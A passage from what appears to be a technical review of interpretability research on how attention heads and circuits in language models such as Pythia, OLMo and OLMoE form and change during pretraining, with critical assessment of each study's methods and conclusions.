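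Xu attributes the difference to architecture on the mistaken grounds that OLMo 1B and OLMoE learned from the same text, a filtered web collection called DCLM. AI2 trained OLMo 1B on its own earlier collection, Dolma 1.7. AI2's *OLMoE 1B 7B 0924* (2024) lists a different mixture for OLMoE, and Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) report in *OLMoE* that about 95% of that mixture is DCLM text. They also state that OLMoE differs from the OLMo models in several training settings. One relevant difference is that OLMoE rescales the vectors a head compares when computing its attention weights.

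Xu also compares Pythia with OLMo to isolate the effect of the training text, but the two models differ in architecture and length of training too. No two of the three models differ in only one respect, so the curves cannot show how experts or a particular corpus affect sinks.

### Why the first layers have no sinks

In all three models, Xu found no sinks in the first two layers at any checkpoint. Sinks appeared first in the middle of the network and spread outwards. In Pythia, the first ones were in layers 6 to 14 (counting from 0). None of the eight heads in layer 4 had a sink at 6 billion tokens, but seven did at 21 billion. Layer 2 of OLMoE had no sink until 2.5 trillion tokens, about halfway through training.

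*Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newly trained models with the Pythia 410M architecture. Attention to the first token rose sharply in the middle and later layers. In a second version, a learned gate could scale down the heads' output, and first-token attention stayed much lower throughout training. This fits the idea that a sink lets a head add nothing, since a gated head can do that without a sink.

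Xu calls the absence of sinks in the first two layers an architectural property and suggests that sinks have no use until earlier layers have mixed information between positions. Results from Gu and colleagues point to a more specific reason. In Llama 3 8B, the first token's vector becomes far larger than the others only after the first layers. Its key then lies in a direction that matches most queries (the vectors that other positions compare with the keys), so those positions attend to it. Heads in the earliest layers run before this happens. If this explanation is right, the first layer with sinks should depend on where a model enlarges that vector. That would fit Pythia 1B, where layers 2 and 3 also never acquired a sink.

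### Induction heads that change jobs

Some induction heads also become attention sinks later in training. In all three models, the early and final induction circuits share only about a third of the heads found in either one. Xu measured this overlap as 0.33 in Pythia 1B, 0.33 in OLMo 1B and 0.29 in OLMoE.

In OLMoE, the two strongest induction heads at 20 billion tokens had scores of 165 and 156, which fell to 3 and 1 by the end of training. Another head's score rose from 25 to 165. These figures are consistent with a circuit that lost three of its five early heads and gained two new ones. In Pythia, one head scored 164 at 6.3 billion tokens, nearly as high as the strongest head, but later fell to about the threshold of 50.

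The evidence from OLMo is weaker. Xu says that no heads left the circuit there, which would mean the low overlap reflects growth rather than replacement. Xu's own dates seem to contradict this. Three heads passed at 23 billion tokens, and the final circuit also has three heads, but one of the final three first passed at the last checkpoint. At least one of the early heads must therefore have left.

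A head that loses its induction score might still contribute to induction in some other way. Xu tested this by removing groups of heads and measuring the change in accuracy on the induction sequences.

| Heads removed | Change when the circuit first appeared (points) | Change at the end of training (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: three former induction heads that became sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia: final induction heads | – | −3.8 |
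| OLMoE: all former induction heads | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: one that became a sink | – | −0.3 |
| OLMoE: one that became a duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: induction heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |

The former induction heads that became sinks stopped mattering for this task. The one that became a duplicate-token head still mattered, with an effect 5.5 standard deviations from that of random heads in the same layer. Another OLMoE head also went from induction to duplicate-token attention, but Xu removed it only as part of the group. Both outcomes occur within OLMoE, so the type a head turns into predicts its importance better than the model it belongs to.

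Removing the heads that joined late lowered accuracy by 1.7 points when the circuit first appeared and by 4.3 points at the end, so the work did move to new heads. All effects at the end are small in absolute terms because accuracy by then was only about 4% to 5%, even with every head in place.

Xu says duplicate-token heads remain important because they perform the first step of induction, finding the earlier copy of the current token, but the ablation does not establish this. In the mechanism that Elhage and colleagues described, the induction head finds the match with help from a previous-token head and needs no duplicate-token head. OLMoE may use a second mechanism, in which one head finds the earlier copy and another attends to the token after it. Path patching between the two kinds of head could test this.

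At a threshold of 50, no head that became a sink stopped being one between the checkpoints, and the number of sinks grew from 7 to 63 in Pythia, from 11 to 202 in OLMo and from 4 to 176 in OLMoE. By contrast, of the original 37 OLMoE heads that attend to their own token, 22 dropped out of that group, and 29 other heads joined it. The two dense models, which have no experts, showed little turnover among own-token heads or previous-token heads.

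*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier evidence that many sink heads have limited use for particular tasks, which fits the idea that Xu's former induction heads became inactive. But whether a head acts as a sink can depend on the text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) identifies a head that is a sink on Wikipedia articles but not on code from GitHub. Xu tested only sequences of random tokens, on which many heads have no function to perform. A head that became a sink on those sequences may have switched from induction to another function that random tokens don't activate.

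Each of the three models also comes from a single training run. In six runs of a 51-million-parameter model that differed only in seed, Xu found that different heads performed the same function across runs. Which heads leave or join is therefore probably due to chance. The four former induction heads that became sinks are also weak evidence for a general rule about what such heads become. The turnover itself is better supported, since it occurred in both Pythia and OLMoE.

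### From induction heads to function-vector heads

Random tokens would not reveal what a function-vector head does. When a prompt lists ten words, each followed by its opposite, and then gives an eleventh word, these heads produce an output that represents the task, "give the opposite". If researchers save this output, called a function vector, and add it to the model's activity on another prompt, the model can perform the task without useful examples.

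Yin and Steinhardt scored heads for both induction and function vectors at eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For the induction score, they repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ and added up the attention that head $a$ gives from each repeated token $r'_i$ to the token that followed its first occurrence:

$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

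They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1.

The function-vector score measures what a head's output does for the answer. It takes three steps:

1. For a task $t$, average the head's output over many normal prompts, which gives $\bar a^{\,t}$.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer shows what the task is.
3. Run the model on $\tilde p$ with and without the head's output replaced by $\bar a^{\,t}$, and compare the model's output for the correct answer $y$.

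$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a^{\,t})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

A high score means this one head's average output restores much of the information that the shuffling destroyed. The final score is an average over 37 tasks with 100 prompts each.

Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000, or 2.1 billion tokens, in every model. Their scores rose sharply and then levelled off or declined slightly. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and their scores rose gradually until the end of training. Accuracy on tasks with examples in the prompt began to improve around when the induction heads appeared and kept improving.

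Yin and Steinhardt then followed the individual heads that ranked in the top 2% on either score. Many of the eventual function-vector heads were induction heads first, with induction scores comparable to those of heads that stayed induction heads. Their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no head that first had a high function-vector score and later became an induction head.

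The difference in dates explains part of this asymmetry, because induction heads formed before there were any function-vector heads they could have developed from. But almost 90% of training remained after step 16,000, and no head went back to induction in that time either.

The order of the two dates may also partly reflect how the scores are measured. The induction score depends only on where a head attends, while the function-vector score also depends on whether later layers can turn the head's output into the right answer. A head could produce a good summary of the task well before later layers could use it, and its function-vector score would stay near zero until then.

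### Two explanations for the change

Yin and Steinhardt favour the explanation that learning induction first helps a head later develop the more complex function-vector mechanism, which works better for tasks with examples.

Ablations in the finished models support the second half of this account. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of each type of head with their averages, excluding heads that ranked in the top 2% on the other type's score. Removing function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy on few-shot tasks. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

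The result also qualifies the well-known link between induction heads and in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt found that in models above 345 million parameters, Olsson and colleagues' measure, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. This measure and the ability to learn a task from examples depend on different heads, so researchers cannot infer when that ability develops from when induction heads form.

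The other explanation is that a head might keep its induction mechanism and add others, and its induction score would fall because its attention is divided among them. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely because function-vector heads with low induction scores are important in the finished models. This shows that the function-vector mechanism can work without much induction in the same head, but it doesn't show how the head acquired that mechanism. The stepping-stone account also doesn't explain some function-vector heads, which had low induction scores throughout training.

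Neither explanation has been decisively tested. The decisive test would be to suppress induction heads during training and see whether function-vector heads still form, which Yin and Steinhardt leave to future work. If function-vector heads still formed on time, induction would not be a necessary stage in their development, even though many of them perform it first.

The two studies of turnover could also be describing some of the same heads. Both include a version of Pythia 1B, and in both some early induction heads lose their induction scores. Xu classed the three former induction heads in Pythia as sinks, but had no category for function-vector heads. Computing the three heads' function-vector scores would show whether they had become idle or had turned into function-vector heads.

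### Retrieval heads and the two-trillion-token date

The latest date in this literature, about 2 trillion tokens, comes from Bayram's study of OLMo-2 7B. To find retrieval heads, Bayram hid a sentence such as "The secret passphrase is [five random characters]" in a long passage from an old book, then asked the model for the passphrase. A head's score is the share of trials in which the token it attends to most when the model answers is inside the hidden sentence. Any head that scores above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

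In the finished model, removing the 87 of these heads that Bayram detected lowered accuracy from 100% to zero, while removing 87 random heads had no effect.

Bayram repeated the detection at 45 checkpoints between 84 billion and 3.86 trillion tokens. About 100 of the model's 1,024 heads passed at each checkpoint until roughly 2 trillion tokens. The number then rose about 3.5-fold and leveled off at 300 to 449. Bayram describes the rise as similar to a phase transition and concludes that retrieval heads form late and abruptly.

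The counts do not support that conclusion. About 100 heads passed the test at the first checkpoint, and the finished model has only 81 to 95, depending on the test run. The model may therefore have had enough retrieval heads for perfect recall by 84 billion tokens. At 2 trillion tokens, another 200 to 350 heads began to pass, but most of these no longer passed in the finished model. Bayram does not explain the drop. The 45 checkpoints all come from the main stage of pretraining. AI2 then trained the model further on a different mixture of text, and the drop may have occurred during that stage.

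The low threshold could account for much of the rise. A head passes it by attending most to the hidden sentence in just one trial out of ten, so a modest shift in attention across the whole model could push many heads past it at once. Two other observations fit such a shift. The average size of the weights that produce the heads' queries fell as the count rose (correlation −0.75). And at step 700,000, in the middle of the plateau, the count dropped to 112 and then recovered. It seems unlikely that the model lost some 200 specialised heads and rebuilt them within a few tens of thousands of steps.

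Bayram varied the threshold from 0.05 to 0.3, but to check a different result in finished models. The same check could be run on the training curve, and if the rise disappeared at 0.3, the new heads would be weak ones. A stricter detector would also help, since Bayram's two detectors agreed on only 47% of the combined top heads in OLMo-2. The length of the test passages may also cause instability, because some have 8,192 tokens, while AI2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B* lists a context length of 4,096 for the 7B model.

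The effect of the learning-rate schedule is harder to assess. Bayram names it as a possible influence, along with the optimiser and the mix of training text, but does not compare the curve with any of them. A smoothly declining learning rate would not by itself produce a jump at one point, although it might slowly bring the model to where many heads cross a threshold together. A second run with a different schedule could separate these possibilities, which a single run cannot do. Even without a second run, a list of which heads pass at each checkpoint would show whether the original hundred are the ones that remain at the end.

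## Whole task circuits followed through pretraining

To learn when a model can use a head, and not just when the head forms, researchers start from a task and follow all the components that help produce the right answer. Tigges and colleagues were the first to do this on a broad scale, with four tasks, Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and up to 154 checkpoints per model. Later work has superseded parts of their study. Yao and colleagues have followed one of the four tasks, subject-verb agreement, neuron by neuron, and Li and Subramani have shown that overlap between two circuits made of whole components can mean very little. But Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps the same method while its heads change, and their answer is still the one to examine.

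### Four tasks in one model family

| Task | Example | Right continuation | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | 70 |
| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 to 99 | 200 |
| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | 200 |

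Performance on the first two tasks is the difference between the logits of the right and the wrong word. The other two have several right answers, so Tigges and colleagues compare total probabilities instead. For the greater-than example, the score is

$$\sum_{y=33}^{99} p(y) - \sum_{y=00}^{32} p(y)$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of the two-digit ending $y$.

The study used tasks that small models can learn, and every model except the smallest reached about the same final performance. Once a model had begun to learn a task, it rarely got much worse at it. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn faster. On the greater-than task, all models above 160 million parameters improved at about the same rate. On the indirect object task, models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, and the two largest Pythia models (6.9 and 12 billion parameters, tested only on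 performance) were about as slow as the 160-million-parameter one.

### How the model gets from "John" to "Mary"

Kevin Wang and colleagues first worked out the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, an older OpenAI model. Tigges and colleagues repeated the analysis on the final checkpoint of Pythia 160M and found much the same circuit. On the sentence in the table, it works like this:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". Induction heads attend to "and", the token that followed the first "John". In both cases, the second "John" now carries the information that this name has occurred before.
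2. At the last token, "to", S-inhibition heads (the S stands for the subject, John) pick up this information and pass it on.
3. Name-mover heads, also at "to", look for a name to copy. The signal from the S-inhibition heads steers them away from "John", so they attend to "Mary" and raise its logit.
4. Copy-suppression heads attend to earlier words that the model is already inclined to predict and lower their logits. Both names are likely by this point, and the heads mostly lower "John", which has occurred twice.

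The fourth step works differently in GPT-2 small, where copy-suppression heads lower the right name's score and make the model worse at the task. Copy-suppression heads also don't depend on the S-inhibition heads, so the circuit has two partly separate ways to favor "Mary", by raising the right name's score and by lowering the wrong one's.

The circuit also differs slightly within the Pythia family. In Pythia 160M, it has no duplicate-token heads and relies on induction heads for the first step, while the larger models use both.

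### Greater-than and successor heads

The greater-than sentence contains the pattern that induction heads respond to. The first "17" is followed by "32", so an induction head at the second "17" attends to "32". Copying "32" would be a mistake, because the war may not have ended in the year it began. A successor head that attends to "32" makes "33" more likely instead, which is a valid answer.

But "33" is only one of 67 valid endings, and earlier work on fully trained models found that the task depends on MLP blocks as well as attention heads. Tigges and colleagues didn't date when these blocks took on their roles, because researchers don't yet have a general description of what the blocks do that could serve as a test. The pronoun and agreement circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks, so for those two tasks they dated when the ability appeared but not when any type of component formed.

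### When the parts appear

Induction heads appear soon after 2 billion tokens in most of the models, and the greater-than ability follows immediately. Successor heads appear around the same time. Name-mover heads appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the model begins to prefer "Mary" or just before. Copy-suppression heads appear in the same period, but the speed at which they develop and their strength vary more from model to model.

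None of these dates depends much on model size. The largest model in which Tigges and colleagues searched for circuits has 40 times as many parameters as the smallest, yet the components appear within a few billion tokens of each other in the two models. However, Pythia has only about four checkpoints between 2 and 8 billion tokens, so one model could form its name-mover heads in half as many tokens as another and the two dates might still be only one checkpoint apart.

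Tigges and colleagues conclude that these heads are probably responsible for the abilities, because the heads contribute most to each circuit and appear as performance rises or just before. The method may explain part of this match in timing. They count only heads that the circuit search selects, and the search is unreliable until the model can do the task. Scoring every head at every checkpoint would avoid this problem.

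### Heads that lose their function

In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name-mover head after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. The name-mover score is calculated from a head's output weights, so the head stopped producing the names it would have copied, rather than only shifting its attention elsewhere.

The main successor head, head 9 in layer 5, lost its function towards the end of training, as head 0 in layer 11 became a stronger successor head. Performance on the two tasks stayed level throughout. Earlier studies missed such changes because they followed models for 50 million tokens or less, and over that period the components looked permanent once formed.

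It is unknown how a model maintains its performance through these changes. Tigges and colleagues suggest self-repair, in which later components compensate when an earlier one stops contributing, but they did not test this. Total successor behaviour in the circuits also declined in the long run, while performance on the greater-than task held up. They suggest that fewer heads may each have gained a larger effect. Alternatively, the MLP blocks may have taken over some of the computation.

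Tigges and colleagues also compared each circuit's full list of components from checkpoint to checkpoint. The lists were more stable in larger models and grew more similar to the final list as training went on, but the pronoun circuit still changed considerably late in training.

Larger models also had larger circuits, with correlations between model size and average circuit size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With only six Pythia sizes in this range, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and only the correlation for the greater-than task does.

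### Does the algorithm stay the same?

If the heads change and the performance doesn't, the new heads may be doing the same job as the old ones, or the model may have found another way to do the task. Tigges and colleagues tested this on the indirect object circuit. At each checkpoint they searched for heads of the known types again, then used path patching to measure how much of each step those heads account for:

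$$\text{share} = \frac{\sum_{h \in K} |e(h \to R)|}{\sum_{h} |e(h \to R)|}$$

Here $e(h \to R)$ is the effect on the logit difference of changing what head $h$ sends to the receivers $R$. The top line adds up this effect over the heads of the known types, $K$, and the bottom line adds it up over all heads that could affect the receivers.

| Receivers | Known types | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Output logits | Name-mover and copy-suppression heads | Above 70% |
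| Name-mover heads | S-inhibition heads | Generally above 50% |
| S-inhibition heads | Induction and duplicate-token heads | Generally above 50% |

The shares were computed at every checkpoint of Pythia 160M after the circuit had formed, and at about a third of the checkpoints of the larger models. They stayed fairly level in every model and did not shift dramatically when individual heads lost their functions.

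This test could have failed, because the shares would have fallen if the work had moved to heads of an unknown type. But Tigges and colleagues based it on the final circuit, so it can only show whether the final method is present. They also began measuring only after every type of head in that circuit had appeared, so the test would have missed any earlier method that used fewer types.

A change could also go unnoticed after that point. The first share combines name-mover heads with copy-suppression heads. When head 6 in layer 4 stopped moving names, copy-suppression heads could have taken over its part of the effect without changing the share. The model would then have shifted from raising "Mary" towards lowering "John", which is a different way of solving the task. Reporting the two types separately would show whether this happened. The third share has the same problem because it combines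 induction and duplicate-token heads. Where a share is only a little above 50%, nearly half of the effect comes from unclassified heads, which could change completely without being noticed.

The task does not require this circuit. Adhikari (2026), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained small models on a symbolic version of the task. A model with one layer, two attention heads and no MLP blocks solved it perfectly. Ordinary sentences are harder than symbols, so Pythia may never have used anything so simple. But other solutions exist, so a model that can do the task may not be using the circuit found at its final checkpoint.

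Even in a finished model, one circuit may not represent the whole task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) varied surface features of a task's sentences, such as the number of people mentioned, and searched for a circuit on each variant. Circuits from one variant often failed on another, including on the indirect object task in all three models tested. Pairs in which each circuit failed on the other's variant shared a median of 45% of their strongest connections, compared with 54% for pairs in which each circuit worked on the other's variant. The difference is small, so overlap is a poor guide to whether one circuit can replace another. Tigges and colleagues used 70 sentences from a single generator, so their result supports stability only on that kind of sentence, and a model could have changed its method for others.

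They acknowledge that they studied a single model family, and results from OLMo-2 1B give some reason for caution about others. When AI2 switched that model to selected text at the end of training, its indirect object circuit became much less necessary, and Li and Subramani found that it also became less consistent. The components shared by nearly all sentences made up only 7% of the average sentence's circuit. The drop in necessity is hard to interpret because the model has only 272 heads and MLP blocks, and removing even a few at random greatly lowers its accuracy. But Pythia's training had no such switch, so the stability of its circuit is little evidence of what happens when the training text changes.

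The claim that the algorithm is stable is therefore based on one task. Nobody has run the equivalent test on the greater-than task, where the successor heads declined.

### Semantic roles

Semantic roles describe who did what to whom, where, when and with what. In "The courier delivered the package to the office with the truck", the office is the goal of the delivery and the truck is its instrument. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) followed circuits for eight such roles through the training of Pythia models with 14 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They also compared the Pythia models with the fully trained Llama 3.2 1B.

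Their test sentences come in pairs that differ only in the words that mark the role. "The courier delivered the package to the" should be completed with "office", and "The courier delivered the package with the" should be completed with "truck". They kept only pairs on which the model got both answers right, which left several hundred to 1,500 per role. At each checkpoint, they scored the connections with EAP-IG and took the 200 strongest as the circuit, whereas Tigges and colleagues let the circuit's size vary.

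They report three main results:

- The circuits are compact, with 89–92% of the total score in at most 28 components.
- They form through gradual refinement, with no phase transition.
- Circuits in different models share 24–51% of their components.

The first result is less striking than it sounds, because the total covers only the components inside the circuit. With 200 connections, the final circuits in Pythia 1B have 31 to 36 components, so 28 components would hold 78–90% of the score even if it were spread evenly. But the top 20 hold about 90%, compared with 56–65% for an even spread, so the score is moderately concentrated.

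The evidence for gradual formation is mixed. The size and density of the circuits changed fairly smoothly. To look for a sudden change, Aljaafari and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the concentration of the score over training and estimated where the first line gives way to the second. The confidence intervals were very wide, running from 0.3 to 239 billion tokens for the time role. They take this to rule out a sudden transition, but a wide interval shows only that the method could not locate one. The cause could be gradual change, noise or too few checkpoints. For the instrument role, the best estimate falls outside its confidence interval, which suggests the procedure is unstable.

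How well the circuits performed on their own changed unevenly during pretraining. For the beneficiary role (the person something is done for), performance jumped at 105 billion tokens and then dropped sharply.

The study gives two dates for each role: when removing the circuit begins to hurt performance consistently, and when the list of the top 20 components becomes stable from one checkpoint to the next. Converted to tokens, the dates for Pythia 1B are:

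| Role | Removal hurts (billion tokens) | List is stable (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 0 | 2.1 |
| Instrument | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Path | 0.13 | 2.1 |
| Location | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Time, source, topic | 1.1 | 10.5 |
| Beneficiary | never | 105 |

The first row shows that something is wrong with the early dates. At zero tokens the model has random weights, so it can't have a circuit for goals. The date for the instrument role is hardly more plausible, at about a thirtieth of the tokens Pythia needs to form induction heads. After so little training, the model almost certainly can't predict "truck", and a circuit search on a task the model can't do gives meaningless results. The early dates for a stable list are doubtful too. Pythia's first checkpoints are so close together that neighbouring ones may have similar circuits only because the model has had little time to change.

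Aljaafari and colleagues also conclude that a circuit's structure settles before the model comes to depend on it. In Pythia 1B, however, they date both events for seven roles, and in all seven the dependence comes first or the two coincide. In the 14-million-parameter model, only some of the roles fit the conclusion.

Component overlap between models was 0.24 for the 14- and 410-million-parameter models, 0.42 for the 410-million and 1-billion ones, and 0.51 for Pythia 1B and Llama 1B, which different organisations trained on different text. For two sets of 30 components, 0.51 means that about 20 are the same. MLP blocks could account for most of this overlap. They can be matched by layer, because each layer has one and both 1-billion-parameter models have 16 layers. Attention heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so there is no reason for head 5 in one model to correspond to head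 5 in another. In diagrams of the eight final circuits in Pythia 1B, 14 to 16 components per circuit are not attention heads, so each circuit probably includes most of the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani found that these blocks tend to be used in every task. Overlap in connections was much lower, at 0.11 to 0.17.

It is also unclear how much the task depends on roles. The two sentences in a pair are identical until the preposition, so a model could succeed by learning that "with the" often precedes tools and "to the" often precedes places, without linking the noun to the verb. As a control, Aljaafari and colleagues swapped phrases such as "with the" for others such as "using the". The circuits for two roles worked about as well as before, which shows that they don't depend on one exact phrase, but they could still rely on a set of associations between prepositions and nouns. A better test would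 use sentences in which the same preposition introduces different roles depending on the verb.

### Labels learned from the prompt

The indirect object circuit forms within the first few percent of Pythia's training, but a more elaborate circuit in the OLMo-2 models forms over a much longer period. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that pair sentences with made-up labels. For example, complaints might be followed by "bar" and compliments by "foo". To label a new sentence, the model has to infer the rule from the prompt.

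Gao and Gao worked out the circuit in three finished models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. The details below are for Qwen3-4B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

1. About twenty "writer" heads in the middle layers copy the class of each example sentence (complaint or compliment) to the label that follows it.
2. Sixteen duplicate-token heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred before. Later heads combine this into a single signal at the end of the prompt.
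3. About ninety "reader" heads in the upper layers compare the class of the new sentence with the classes stored at the labels. They attend to the labels that match and copy them.
4. About two dozen "brake" heads push against the most recent label, which the readers would otherwise favour.

The repeat signal acts as a gate on the readers. A head turns raw scores into attention weights by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the total. If $n$ of the $N$ labels match, the attention that a reader gives to the matching labels is

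$$m = \frac{n\,e^{L}}{n\,e^{L} + (N - n) + r + e^{S}}$$

where $L$ is the raw score of a matching label, $S$ is that of the first token in the prompt, $r$ stands for the rest of the text, and labels that don't match have a score of 0. When no label repeats, $S$ is high, so the readers act as sink heads and copy almost nothing. When Gao and Gao added the repeat signal to such prompts, $S$ fell relative to $L$ by 1.75 to 3.65 in three strong readers. This makes the first token 6 to 38 times weaker as a competitor for attention.

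To see the order in which the abilities appear, they tested six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B. Each test used 30 prompts with two labels that each occur twice, and 30 with four labels that each occur once. Both models already copied repeated labels at their first checkpoints, at 21 and 42 billion tokens. In the 1B model, this copying already depended on duplicate-token heads, and removing them turned a slight preference for the right label into a clear preference for the wrong one.

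Withholding a label when none repeats came later in the 1B model:

| Tokens seen by OLMo-2 1B (billions) | Prompts without repeats that still get a label |
|---|---|
| 21 | 63% |
| 105 | 73% |
| 315 | 60% |
| 839 | 13% |
| 1,890 | 3% |
| 3,990 | 17% |

The change happens between 315 and 839 billion tokens and is far too large to be chance variation from using 30 prompts. The 7B model was already down to 17% at its first checkpoint, at 42 billion tokens.

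The ability to choose the right label by class appeared last. On prompts without repeats, the 7B model had come to prefer the right label by 630 billion tokens of training, but the 1B model never did.

Gao and Gao explain the order by how the parts depend on each other. Copying a repeated label requires only that the model detect the repetition and copy. Withholding restricts copying, so it doesn't affect the output until the model copies. Choosing by class requires the most parts, because the readers can't match anything until the writers have stored the classes at the labels and other heads have computed the class of the new sentence.

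This explains why copying comes first, but not why withholding comes before choosing by class. The readers need stored classes but not a gate. Gao and Gao showed this in the same paper by training a model with 3.4 million parameters from scratch on a synthetic version of the task. The model learned to choose by class without developing a gate. A gate formed only when they changed the training data so that copying a label was never rewarded on prompts without repeats. The order of these two steps in OLMo-2 may therefore reflect how useful each is for predicting ordinary text.

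It may also reflect the choice of prompts. Gao and Gao tested for choice by class on prompts without repeats, where a working gate keeps the readers on the first token. Adding the repeat signal to such prompts strengthened the preference for the right label by 1.75 nats in Qwen3 0.6B and 1.11 nats in Qwen3 8B. The 7B model might therefore have been able to match classes some time before the test could detect it. Prompts with repeated labels, built so that copying alone can't give the right answer, would date this ability more reliably.

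These dates are also for behaviour, and the heads behind it may differ from those in Qwen. In the fully trained 1B model, 17% of prompts without repeats got a label, and removing the duplicate-token heads raised that share to 73%. These heads help to open the gate in Qwen but seem to help keep it closed in the 1B model, so the 1B model may withhold labels by a different mechanism. The fully trained 7B model behaves like Qwen, but its early checkpoints behave like the 1B model, so it may have changed how it withholds labels while continuing to withhold them. Tigges and colleagues looked for this kind of change in the indirect object circuit and did not find it.

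Model size also matters far more here than it did for the circuits in Pythia. The 7B model was withholding labels after at most 42 billion tokens, while the 1B model was not yet doing so after 315 billion. Gao and Gao also tested Pythia 1.4B, but it performed at chance on the task at all six checkpoints. The finding that model size hardly affects when circuits form therefore comes from tasks that almost any model can learn, and it doesn't extend to this one.

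## Subject-verb agreement followed neuron by neuron

Tigges and colleagues could not determine when the parts of the agreement circuit, which are mostly MLP blocks, formed. Yao and colleagues got further by tracking individual neurons inside the blocks, in Pythia 1B and in ten training runs of Pythia 410M. Theirs is the most detailed history of a single circuit so far.

### The task and the neuron count

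The test sentences are about people, as in "The guard near the doctors", which needs "is". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would wrongly prefer "are". Each sentence comes in a singular and a plural version, and the model gets the pair right only if it prefers the right verb in both, so a model that always preferred "is" would score zero.

A circuit for subject-verb agreement must register at the subject whether the noun is plural. Attention heads, the only components that can move information between words, must then carry this to the last word before the verb, where the circuit must raise the probability of the correct verb form.

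To find the neurons at the subject, Yao and colleagues use relevance patching (RelP), one of the two search methods that Li and Subramani compared. Each neuron $n$ gets the score

$$\text{score}_n = \mathbb{E}\left[v_n\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v_n}\right]$$

where $v_n$ is the neuron's activity and $m$ is the log ratio between the probabilities of the right and the wrong verb. The agreement gap is the average of $m$. The size of the circuit, $k_{50}$, is the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that are together at least 50% necessary and 50% sufficient for this gap.

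### Agreement comes first, then the circuit shrinks

At 1.1 billion tokens (step 512), every model still gave the singular verb a higher probability whatever the subject was, and got less than 2% of the pairs right. By 4.2 billion tokens (step 2,000), the ten 410M runs had a median accuracy of 96.9%, and Pythia 1B got 99.0%. The median agreement gap had reached 3.35, so the right verb was typically about 28 times as probable as the wrong one.

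The gap hardly changed after that. Accuracy fell slightly, to a median of 91.7% in the 410M runs and 94.8% in Pythia 1B. At the end of training, all of Pythia 1B's errors were on sentences where the second noun differs in number from the subject.

The number of neurons changed far more. The 410M runs with seeds 3 and 4 had trouble late in training, so the table shows them separately.

| Tokens seen (billions) | $k_{50}$, Pythia 1B | Median $k_{50}$, other eight 410M runs | $k_{50}$, seed 3 | $k_{50}$, seed 4 |
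|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 555 | 473 | 491 | 446 |
| 10.5 | 83 | 154 | 68 | 357 |
| 17 | 42 | 51 | 35 | 349 |
| 38 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 160 |
| 105 | 41 | 16 | 12 | 35 |
| 300 | 31 | 14 | 30 | 255 |

Most of the drop in neuron count happened early. In the eight regular runs, the median count fell by about 90% between 4.2 and 17 billion tokens, with 94% of training still to come. The counts sometimes rose again later. Seeds 2 and 9 ended at 48 and 58 neurons, about twice their lowest counts. Both kept nearly all of their earlier neurons and added new ones, although some of the rise may come from interpolating between powers of two.

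Another limitation is that $k_{50}$ counts only neurons at the subject. In Pythia 1B, the strongest RelP score at the preposition rose from 0.002 at 4.2 billion tokens to 0.24 at the end, and the strongest score at the last word before the verb rose from 0.01 to 0.69. The circuit therefore gained important neurons at other positions while the part at the subject shrank. Without a count over all positions, it is unclear how much smaller the whole circuit became.

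### The signal moves from layer 15 to layer 13

The head that carries the information also changed. Yao and colleagues scored each head in Pythia 1B by the lower of its necessity and sufficiency.

| Tokens seen (billions) | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 49% | 31% | below 4% |
| 10.5 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 17 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 38 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
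| 105 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 300 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

Head 7 in layer 13 became the strongest at some point between 17 and 38 billion tokens, but the shift was gradual. All three heads carried a substantial part of the signal for at least 27 billion tokens, from 10.5 to 38 billion.

The neurons changed route along with the heads. To trace a neuron's route, Yao and colleagues measured its sufficiency, then measured it again while holding one head's input from that position fixed:

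$$\mathrm{RSuff}_{n\to h} = \mathrm{Suff}(n) - \mathrm{Suff}(n;\ h\text{ blocked})$$

The difference is the part of the neuron's effect that passes through head $h$. Early in training, most of the top neurons worked through head 7 in layer 15. Many then worked through both this head and the one in layer 13 for a while, and by the end most worked through the layer 13 head. This is good evidence that the model kept much of its machinery for detecting plurals and changed which head carries the result.

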